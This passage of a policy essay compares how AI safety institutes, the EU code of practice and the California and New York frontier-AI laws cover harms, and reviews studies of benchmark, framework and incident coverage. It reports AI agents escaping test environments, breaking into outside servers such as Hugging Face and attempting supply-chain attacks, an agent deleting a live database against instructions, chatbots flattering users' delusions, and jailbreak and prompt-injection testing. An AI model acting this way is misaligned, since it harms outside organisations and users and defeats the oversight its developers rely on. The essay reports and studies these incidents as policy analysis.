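Political disagreement may explain the exclusion better than any argument about expertise. The government's announcement paired bias with freedom of speech, and Kyle told Parliament that the team's work was not about "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". The institute depends on American companies for its models, so it had an obvious interest in avoiding that quarrel in early 2025, although no minister gave this as a reason. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the other half of the change, the closer partnership with the Ministry of Defence, arguing that advanced models have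 security weaknesses that make them risky in military use.

### The UK institute in 2026

In the largest event of the institute's year, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its tests and investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's systems depend on). In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A test for one listed harm had again produced evidence about another, and this time the institute had exposed outsiders to the danger.

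The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gave the institute further security work, including planning for serious incidents caused by AI agents.

On 30 November its directors published a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, they believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI and proposed four international "guardrails", which covered human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse, but not unfair treatment.

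The institute still has no legal power to demand access to a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call it highly effective and credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but they warn that its access depends on companies' goodwill. A wider mandate would not remove that dependence, and it would be much safer to grant if the institute had a legal right of access. Without one, a company that disliked the results of a bias test could stop sharing its models, and the institute would also lose its early view of cyber and biological risks.

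### The American institute and its replacement

The US AI Safety Institute also began in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards. Its 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Like its British counterpart, it tested for a narrower set of harms than its strategy covered. The two institutes jointly examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. They measured the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the strength of Claude's safeguards, but did not measure discrimination.

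In June 2025 the Commerce Department replaced the institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to look for back doors and "malign foreign influence" in AI systems made by America's adversaries. The following month the White House published a plan in which it told CAISI to study whether Chinese models censor their answers or repeat the Communist Party's talking points.

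CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on ability, cost, security and political content. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

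The last result is a kind of finding about bias. The British government had treated political slant as something a security institute should avoid, while the American government treated Chinese slant as a security question. The American test is reasonable, since a government can fairly worry about foreign propaganda in software its citizens use. But questions about Chinese Party narratives can't show whether an American model favours an American party. The Trump administration addressed domestic slant separately, in a July 2025 order that required federal agencies to buy only politically neutral models. Neither policy requires anyone to check whether a chatbot gives poorer teenagers worse career advice.

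CAISI and the British institute still work together. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. The assessment covered only cyberattacks, the harm where the two governments' priorities overlap most.

### Australia's wider remit

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name, and planned to open it in early 2026. Its remit covers the dangerous abilities of advanced models and the harms people experience when someone uses an AI system on them, which could include discrimination, bad advice and emotional dependence. Like the British and American institutes, it is not a regulator, but it is meant to help existing regulators and ministers respond.

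The Australian government gave its institute A$29.9 million, or roughly £15 million. The British taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute started with £100 million. Australia's institute has about 15% of that amount to cover a wider remit than Britain's institute now has. Split equally among ten kinds of harm, the Australian money would provide £1.5 million for each, which might pay for a few good studies but not for a team that could keep up with every new model.

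In May 2026 Australia's institute agreed with the British institute to share research and work together on evaluation methods. The sensible division would be for Australia to rely on British tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons and spend its own money on the harms that Britain has excluded. But the agreement could also lead Australia to neglect those harms, because Britain has the most tests to share but none for bias, and a small staff will find it easier to run an existing test than to invent one.

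## Laws that list the risks: the EU code, California and New York

A minister removed bias from the British institute's mandate with a press release. Removing a risk from a list with legal force is harder, and a company that ignores such a list can be fined. Developers of the most advanced models now have to work with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act. All three list weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. The EU code also includes manipulation and a duty to search for any other risks.

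### Four named risks and a search for others

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code that companies can follow to meet this requirement. The code's safety rules are in its *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the code had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, and they warned that this threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

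A company that signs the chapter must always assess four risks:

- CBRN weapons and materials: the model makes an attack or accident much easier or much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on a power grid.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

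The company must then search for other systemic risks, starting with a list of candidates under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples are wide-ranging and include public mental health, discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, the concentration of power, non-consensual intimate images and "non-human welfare". The company must also consider serious incidents, near misses and any warnings from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

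The company then analyses the candidate risks and decides which are systemic. Under the code, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. A large number of users or a harm that is hard to reverse strengthens the case, but neither is essential.

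Many everyday harms could lack the first feature. Suppose a chatbot gives bad dieting advice to ten million teenagers. If a two-year-old model gives the same advice, the risk isn't obviously specific to the most advanced models. The company does this analysis itself, so it decides which candidate risks qualify. The drafters could hardly have left out the specificity condition, because it comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk.

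A risk that passes this screening gets nearly the same treatment as the four named ones. The company must write scenarios, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. For the named risks, it must define measurable levels of ability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For any other risk, it may use a different measure if ability levels don't suit that risk. This helps with harms such as emotional dependence, which tests of ability tend to miss.

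The duty to report incidents covers more harms than the duty to test. A company must tell the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Harm to one person is enough to trigger the duty. The company must consider past incidents when it next compiles its list of risks, so it may have to reconsider a harm it once ruled out.

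### Discrimination in the drafts

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The final text treats AI systems that create or improve other AI systems as a possible source of loss of control. Discrimination, however, had moved by the third draft, in March 2025, to a second list of risks that a company could consider but did not have to.

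Civil society groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the draft had made fundamental rights optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission with a similar complaint, arguing that a code of practice should not narrow a law that legislators had already agreed on. Meta, by contrast, refused to sign the final code, saying it went far beyond the Act.

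The best argument for moving discrimination is that software doesn't have to be advanced to discriminate. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators, reports that Amazon gave up on automating its hiring in 2015 after finding that its system excluded women. Since no model of that era would count as advanced now, it is hard to describe discrimination as a risk specific to the most capable models of 2025.

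The final text compromises on discrimination, which is not one of the four named risks but is among the examples that a company must draw on when it compiles its list. The drafters also shortened the code, from 16 commitments for models with systemic risk in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten in the final version.

### One definition in two states

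The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to follow it. The definition of catastrophic risk combines a size and a cause. The developer's model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have done at least one of three things:

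- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this definition almost word for word. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

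| Clause | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Significant impact on the EU market | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident | Same as California |
| Named risks or causes | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, evading control | Same as California |
| Search for other risks | Yes | No | No |
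| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

To count as a catastrophe under either law, an accident must be large enough and have one of the listed causes. An explosion like the one at Texas City, which killed 15 people and injured 180, would be large enough if at least 36 of the injuries were serious. But if it happened at a refinery where an AI model controlled the valves, and the model had simply misread a gauge, it would not count, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control.

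Both states lowered the casualty threshold while drafting their laws. An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 victims, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives New York's original figure as at least 100 deaths. The final figure is far below the thousands of victims in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the two laws cover much smaller disasters than OpenAI's framework does, from a fixed set of causes.

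California's law doesn't provide for a regular review of its definition of "catastrophic risk" that could add causes as new harms appear. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but these determine which companies the law covers, not which harms. The legislature can still amend the law at any time. In New York, by contrast, a new office within the Department of Financial Services must publish a yearly report from 2028, in which it can recommend any change to the law.

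New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Violations include failing to follow the company's own published framework. The fines give companies a reason to keep the promises in their frameworks, but they may also encourage companies to promise as little as the law allows, since breaking any extra promise could lead to a fine.

The California and New York laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure, and most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A small company with devoted users, such as the maker of Replika, would probably be outside all three texts.

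### Delusions, hiring and an escape

The differences are easier to see with particular harms.

| Harm | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot worsens users' delusions | Companies must consider it but can rule it out; they must report serious cases | Not covered |
| Hiring software discriminates widely | Companies must consider it and can rule it out more easily; they must report breaches of rights law | Not covered |
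| An agent escapes from a test | A named risk, but the Act's research exemption may apply | Companies must plan for a catastrophic escape; they need not report most smaller ones |

A chatbot might agree every night for three months with a man who believes that his neighbours are poisoning him. The EU code's definition of manipulation fits this case badly. It mentions long conversations and influence that people cannot detect, but it describes a strategic effort aimed at large populations or powerful people, and nobody is targeting this man. The search for other risks fits better, because public mental health is one of the code's examples.

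The company then has to decide whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. It could argue that it isn't, since the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 involved a model that was almost a year old. It could also argue that the risk grows with ability, because newer models remember more about their users and sustain a delusion more convincingly. Either conclusion seems defensible, so the duty is weak: a company can in good faith choose the one that requires less of it. But if the man ends up in hospital and the company learns of the chatbot's role, it has 15 days to report the case.

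Under the American laws, 5,000 such men would be 5,000 separate incidents with one victim each, and agreeing with a user isn't one of the listed causes. Both states have other laws that require operators of companion chatbots to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but these do little for a deluded user who never mentions suicide.

Suppose thousands of employers screen applicants with the same model, and it marks down people over 50. The EU code lists "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk, and a bias in one model would spread through the products that employers buy. But the example of Amazon's system makes the risk easy to rule out as nothing new. The reporting duty doesn't help much either, because the company that made the model may never learn how employers' software treats applicants.

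The AI Act deals with discrimination mainly through its separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. One rule requires some organisations to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. These are mostly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, so an ordinary employer would not have to do the assessment. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that this duty will apply from 2 December 2027.

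California and New York made the same division. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which focus on issues such as bias and discrimination. The Californian background paper calls the risks of automated decisions concrete and common, and those of the most advanced models "speculative and remote" but potentially catastrophic. It treats automated decision systems and advanced models as separate technologies with separate remedies. That description is less accurate now that an employer can ask a general-purpose chatbot to pick the best ten of 300 CVs than it was when companies screened applicants with small, specialised programs.

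SB 53 leaves out discrimination, but other rules cover it. California's civil rights rules have expressly covered automated hiring tools since October 2025, and New York City requires bias audits, though these have faults. But these rules apply mainly to employers and the tools they use. Neither state's law on advanced models requires the developer to check its model for bias before thousands of employers start using it.

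Loss of control is on every list, so the escaped agent looks like the easy case. California's law applies to a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it covers models that are never released. A large developer must explain how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

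If an agent escapes, breaks into another company's servers and copies files but injures nobody, California doesn't generally require a report, because a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company must still report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has "materially" increased, a threshold lawyers could dispute.

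### Manipulation returns at OpenAI

The EU's list visibly affected at least one company. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, then 13 months later, on 28 May 2026, published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) says the new framework covers cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

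These are the EU code's four risks. The document also addresses California's law, but that law contains nothing about manipulation, so the document almost certainly includes manipulation because of the code. Anthropic has similarly added a tier for harmful manipulation.

The code lists manipulation as a risk from the start, so companies have to find a way to measure it, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves hard-to-measure risks off its list. Signatories also commit to basing release decisions on whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. At least on paper, a bad result on manipulation can therefore once again delay an OpenAI release in Europe.

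This is easy to overstate. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and manipulation is still missing from it. A company can also satisfy a legal duty with a modest test. And because the code defines manipulation as strategic, the flattering update might still have passed a careful assessment under it.

### The search for a fifth risk

The catch-all duty is much less visible in public documents than the named risks. OpenAI's announcement introduces the four with the word "including" but doesn't name a fifth. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, keeps a collection that includes a company framework from November 2025. That framework calls the four its "primary risk categories" and leaves any others to a general identification process.

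A company may still have studied a risk that its public documents don't mention. The code requires it to publish only summaries of its framework and model reports, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders couldn't distinguish a company that listed mental health as a possible risk, studied it for a month and ruled it out from one that spent ten minutes on the whole process of identifying risks.

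The AI Office can tell them apart because signatories must record the key decisions in their risk assessments and hand over that record on request. With very little effort, the office could ask each company which risks it considered and rejected, and why. The answers would show whether the duty has any effect.

The European Commission's August 2026 press statement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gives the code's four named risks as examples of large-scale harm and adds a fifth, "threats to fundamental rights". The statement doesn't change the code, but it suggests that the Commission, as enforcer, sees its job as covering more than those four risks.

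A duty to look for new risks also requires someone in government to look for them. When the experts who led the drafting of the code finished in 2025, they warned that at the AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan" the frontier of AI development, because the staff always had urgent deadlines. They asked for a unit to do this and for regular reviews of the code, perhaps every two years. There has been some progress since. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on new capabilities and incidents, and that the forum's members discussed AI companions as a possible subject for future work. If the office gave companies advice on AI companions, the companies would have to take it into account when they next compiled their lists of risks.

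### Agents that left their test environments

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after several security incidents at AI companies. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

The Commission used its new powers the same month to ask leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how officials can get access to a model, appoint independent experts and run a case that may end in a fine.

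In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the escapes. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the office wanted to know whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

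The Commission's questions became more detailed in November. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to use its full powers, including fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

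Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

The enquiries may fail for a reason unrelated to the list of risks. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, and both escapes happened during testing, so several lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter think the Act could still apply, because the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

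The code partly supports the Commission. Its opening states that companies should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act, which weakens any claim that the Act was irrelevant. But the code stresses that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. And because the code is a voluntary way of meeting the Act's requirements, it can hardly create a duty that the Act does not.

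The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a planned trial outside the laboratory. Nobody planned these break-ins, so this limit is hard to apply to them, even though they put an agent inside another company's servers. The Commission has a better case if the model involved was already on sale, because the exemption is for work done before that point. But the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model.

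The problem is when the AI Act applies, which the list of risks doesn't show. The list includes loss of control, which the code describes at length, and an agent that escapes and attacks a stranger's computers is a clear example. But if the lawyers are right, the AI Act gave OpenAI no duties over its agent on the day it broke into Hugging Face, though it would have if the same model had already been on sale. California's list is shorter, but its law expressly covers models that a company uses only internally, so on this point it may reach further than Europe's.

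## What counts of tests, policies and incidents show about coverage

Some risks listed in law may go untested, while companies may test for others that no law names. To find out what examiners across the whole field cover, several research teams sorted test questions, company documents, laws and reported accidents into categories of harm and counted them. The counts are useful but easy to misread, because each depends on the categories the researchers chose, the material they included and how they averaged; for example, leaving out a single test completely changes one of the most striking figures.

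### Nearly 195,000 benchmark questions

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort the 194,955 questions in six public benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice tells companies to consider. A question could have several labels. To check the model, experts labelled 597 questions by hand, and its labels agreed well with theirs.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions tested for hallucination (the tendency to state false things as fact) and 31.2% for unreliable performance. In the whole collection, only 31 questions concerned cyberattacks and 17 concerned CBRN weapons. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

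Prandi and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of the questions relevant to regulation, but their tables show that they divided by all the questions in each benchmark. They then took an unweighted average of the six results, so TruthfulQA, with 790 questions, counts as much as MMLU, with 115,700 exam questions from 57 subjects. Other ways of counting give very different results from the same tables.

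| Method | Hallucination | Bias | Unreliable performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six benchmarks' percentages | 62% | 17% | 31% |
| Share of all questions | 55% | 29% | 18% |
| Share of all questions, leaving out MMLU | 23% | 69% | 10% |

Without MMLU, bias becomes by far the most tested harm, because one specialised benchmark, BBQ, supplies most of the remaining questions. No single row of the three is correct for every purpose. The first is probably the best guide to what benchmark designers choose to test, and the second to what a model would be asked if it were given every test.

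The hallucination label is also very broad. If a model gets the date of a treaty wrong, the method treats the question as a test for hallucination. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, supplies 83% of the hallucination questions. The designers of TruthfulQA set out to provoke false statements, but its 738 hallucination questions are only 0.4% of the collection. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they count hallucination and bias as components of harmful manipulation, and so report 88% coverage for manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

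The zeros are more reliable than the percentages, since no plausible sorting error would miss a large set of questions on self-replication. But they cover only six benchmarks, not everything companies do. The team chose five of the 23 benchmarks it had listed as used by major developers, plus a newer one from outside the list. It left out SecureBio, a set of biology tests that it had recorded OpenAI and Anthropic as using, which partly explains why it found so few questions on CBRN weapons.

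Companies also watch models work on long tasks to see whether they evade oversight, and questions with an answer key can't replace these tests. More than half the pages counted in Anthropic's September 2026 system card were about misalignment. Prandi and colleagues reply that confidential tests are no use as public evidence that a company has complied with the law. Their complaint about accountability is fair, but it doesn't show that nobody examines the harm.

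### The same requests in other languages

Safety tests can include many questions about a harm and still leave it untested for most of the world's population. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave a small open model from Meta 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second Meta model, Llama Guard, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

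Gaikwad dropped the 25 copyright requests. The model reproduced song lyrics in English and seemed to behave better in Yoruba only because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. On the remaining 75 requests, it gave no unsafe answers in English but 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across the other five languages. A company that tested only in English would have recorded a perfect score, and a count of benchmark questions by harm category would not have shown that the other languages were untested.

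Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof, which seems right. It tested one model, and errors by the translator or the judge could account for some of the difference. The highest rate for Yoruba, 24% on one group of requests, comes from six answers that no Yoruba speaker has checked. The 375 prompts are 75 requests translated five times, so they provide less independent evidence than 375 different requests would. The English result of 0 in 75 is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%.

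The experiment ran on a laptop in about two hours, however, so repeating it on other models should take little time or computing power. Gaikwad argues more broadly that automated testing can search a fixed list of harms more thoroughly than people can, but rarely reveals that a harm is missing from the list.

### What developers report when they release a model

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 release reports by developers and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored the reporting on seven subjects from 0 to 3. A vague mention earned 1, a result with little detail about the method earned 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret it earned 3.

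Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. Part of that difference comes from how the team found its material. It searched for outside studies on each subject, such as bias, so those studies were chosen because they covered it. It included developers' reports because they accompanied a model release, whatever subjects they covered, and scored them 0 on every subject they left out.

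Sensitive content, such as hate speech and violence, had the most consistent coverage of any subject. One developer told the researchers that people know more about how to measure it, and another interviewee said that companies worry about toxic output because it threatens their reputation. At the other extreme, only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders can do little to fill that gap because they don't know whom a company employs or what it pays.

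Developers now report less about their environmental impact, even though electricity use is about as measurable as anything in AI. The average reporting score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. One interviewee said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". A harm can therefore lose coverage because it is easy to measure, if the measurements would embarrass developers.

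Reuel and colleagues also report a decline in coverage of bias, and one developer said the company played the subject down because of the political climate. But the average score rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter they studied, so the decline may not have lasted. The scores measure only what developers published, so a company that tested carefully for bias but kept the results private would score 0.

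### Safety frameworks and laws

The companies' safety frameworks concentrate on fewer harms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) marked twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the twelve covered only two to four kinds of risk, typically drawn from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. The median mark for identifying risks was 16%, and marks ranged from 7% for three companies to 32% for OpenAI. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 47%.

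A mark of 16% rates a company's written framework against a standard that older industries took decades to reach. It doesn't measure the share of risks that the company finds. No framework scored above 10% for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk, but a company may do this work without promising it. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for practices outside the framework. They also marked a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

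Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left risks out. Failing to explain omissions is arguably worse than listing few risks, since outsiders can't judge a choice that a company hasn't explained.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compared company policies with three sets of legal rules, using four broad categories of risk.

| Risk category | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU code |
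|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly included | Partly included | Fully included |
| Unintended behaviour | Partly included | Partly included | Fully included |
| Information security | Fully included | Fully included | Fully included |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly included | Not included | Partly included |

The last category covers harms that arise from people's use of AI without an attacker or an obvious malfunction, such as emotional dependence, psychosis and encouragement of self-harm. It is the only category that none of the policies or laws fully includes. They all include just one category, information security, which covers the theft of models and data, though companies would presumably protect their models from theft even if no law mentioned it.

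The comparison is rough. It combines seven companies' policies in one column, and "partly" could describe anything from a sentence to a whole testing programme. None of the four descriptions names discrimination, although a biased model could count as unintended behaviour.

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) sorted 684 U.S. federal documents from 2020 to January 2026 by 24 kinds of risk. Security weaknesses in AI systems appeared in 332 documents, discrimination in 87 and overreliance or unsafe use in 82. Environmental harm appeared in 38, dangers from several AI agents interacting in nine, and the welfare of AI systems in none.

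Many of these mentions are very brief. Only 73 of the 332 documents that mention security set out detailed measures, compared with 37 of the 87 that mention discrimination. The ratio of security documents to discrimination documents is therefore almost four to one for mentions but only two to one for detailed measures.

The collection includes bills that Congress never passed and omits general laws that also apply to AI. Finance, for example, looks neglected in the count, although banks are among the most heavily regulated businesses in the country. Here too, an AI model did the classification, after the wider project compared several models with human experts on just six documents. Hung and colleagues call their result a measure of attention, which doesn't establish whether the rules are adequate.

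A count of harms can also fall because organisations have openly divided the work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI ability. It dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright from the 2025 edition's coverage, partly because a United Nations scientific panel was to consider such broader concerns. Anyone counting harms in the two editions would record four losses, but whether overall coverage fell depends on what the panel does.

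### Incidents as a check on the tests

Incident records can reveal harms that test designers didn't think of. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public reports involving AI agents and similar autonomous systems. In 92 of them, something failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. In July 2025, for instance, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

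They compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark that pairs 17 tools an agent might use with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. In every case, an attacker has planted instructions in material the agent reads. The cases correspond to only three of the 12 kinds of system in the registry, and none could have caught the mistake on Replit, because nobody was attacking the agent.

InjecAgent was designed to test attacks, so it can't fairly be faulted for leaving out accidents, and a comparison with one benchmark can't show that the whole field neglects them. The 92 failures also include some by physical machines that don't use generative AI. If we leave those out and count only cases in which the AI itself acted, the paper's detailed figures give 38 failures without an attacker, 34 of them harmful. Those 34 are still 42% of all the harmful cases that remain after these exclusions, so testing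 agents only against attackers misses a large part of the known harm.

The registry can't show how often agents fail, because it contains only what people chose to disclose. Security researchers publish many demonstrations, while a company whose agent deletes a file has little reason to announce it. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, and their employer sells security products for agents. They also excluded audits of biased output and systems that rank people, so the registry can't be used to judge whether discrimination gets enough testing.

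Brundage and colleagues checked their four categories against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports. Every entry fitted except those about systems outside their subject, such as self-driving cars, and those without very significant harm. This is mildly reassuring, but a category as wide as "unintended behaviour" can hold almost anything. The check also can't detect harms that never become an entry. The four categories deliberately leave out gradual changes, such as people losing skills they no longer practise, and newspapers are unlikely to report these changes as incidents.

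For *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026), Kong searched two incident databases and found 90 relevant cases among about 250 results. Most fell into categories that psychologists and child safety groups had already named. Kong's explanation is that people tend to report extreme cases, which are the ones experts already know about. If so, the overlap doesn't show that the experts' list is nearly complete.

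Kong then used 13 education incidents to generate 65 unsafe requests, mostly about cheating, and gave them to three of Meta's safety filters. Each missed about half. The test is small, and some people would not call cheating a safety problem, but it shows that a filter can be weak on a harm its designers didn't concentrate on. Gaikwad's experiment used the smallest of the three filters to judge answers. That filter may be much better at spotting bomb instructions than plans to cheat in a maths test, but its misses here are a reason to treat both of Gaikwad's counts with care: zero unsafe answers in English and 35 in other languages.

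According to Gaikwad, incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so they underrepresent harm in other languages and remote places. Most safety benchmarks are in English too. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers only in Yoruba, both the benchmark and the database may miss it. Finding no problem in either would then be weak evidence of safety, because both would have missed the harm for the same reason.

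### Why the easiest harm depends on the method

Brundage and colleagues warn that it is easy to audit what is "most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". In these counts, the harm that is easiest to examine changes with the method of examination, so the warning may need refining.

| Method | What it covers most readily | What makes that easy |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Wrong answers, counted as hallucination | Every question has an answer key |
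| Company safety frameworks | CBRN weapons | Experts can describe the threat and set a threshold |
| New York's hiring audits | Selection rates by race and sex | Employers already collect the data |

Companies put CBRN weapons near the top of their lists, but only 17 of the benchmark questions are about them, perhaps because question sets are a poor substitute for expert panels and laboratory trials. Calculating selection rates requires a pool of applicants, which a company doesn't have when it tests a general-purpose model before release.

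A harm is therefore not unmeasurable just because one method can't measure it. Emotional dependence is hard to measure with any of the three methods in the table, because it has no answer key or agreed threshold and employers don't record it. It also rarely produces a single event that newspapers would report. But it may be visible in months of one person's conversations, which the chatbot's maker can study but the designer of a public benchmark usually can't.

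## What the cases share and which remedies widen coverage

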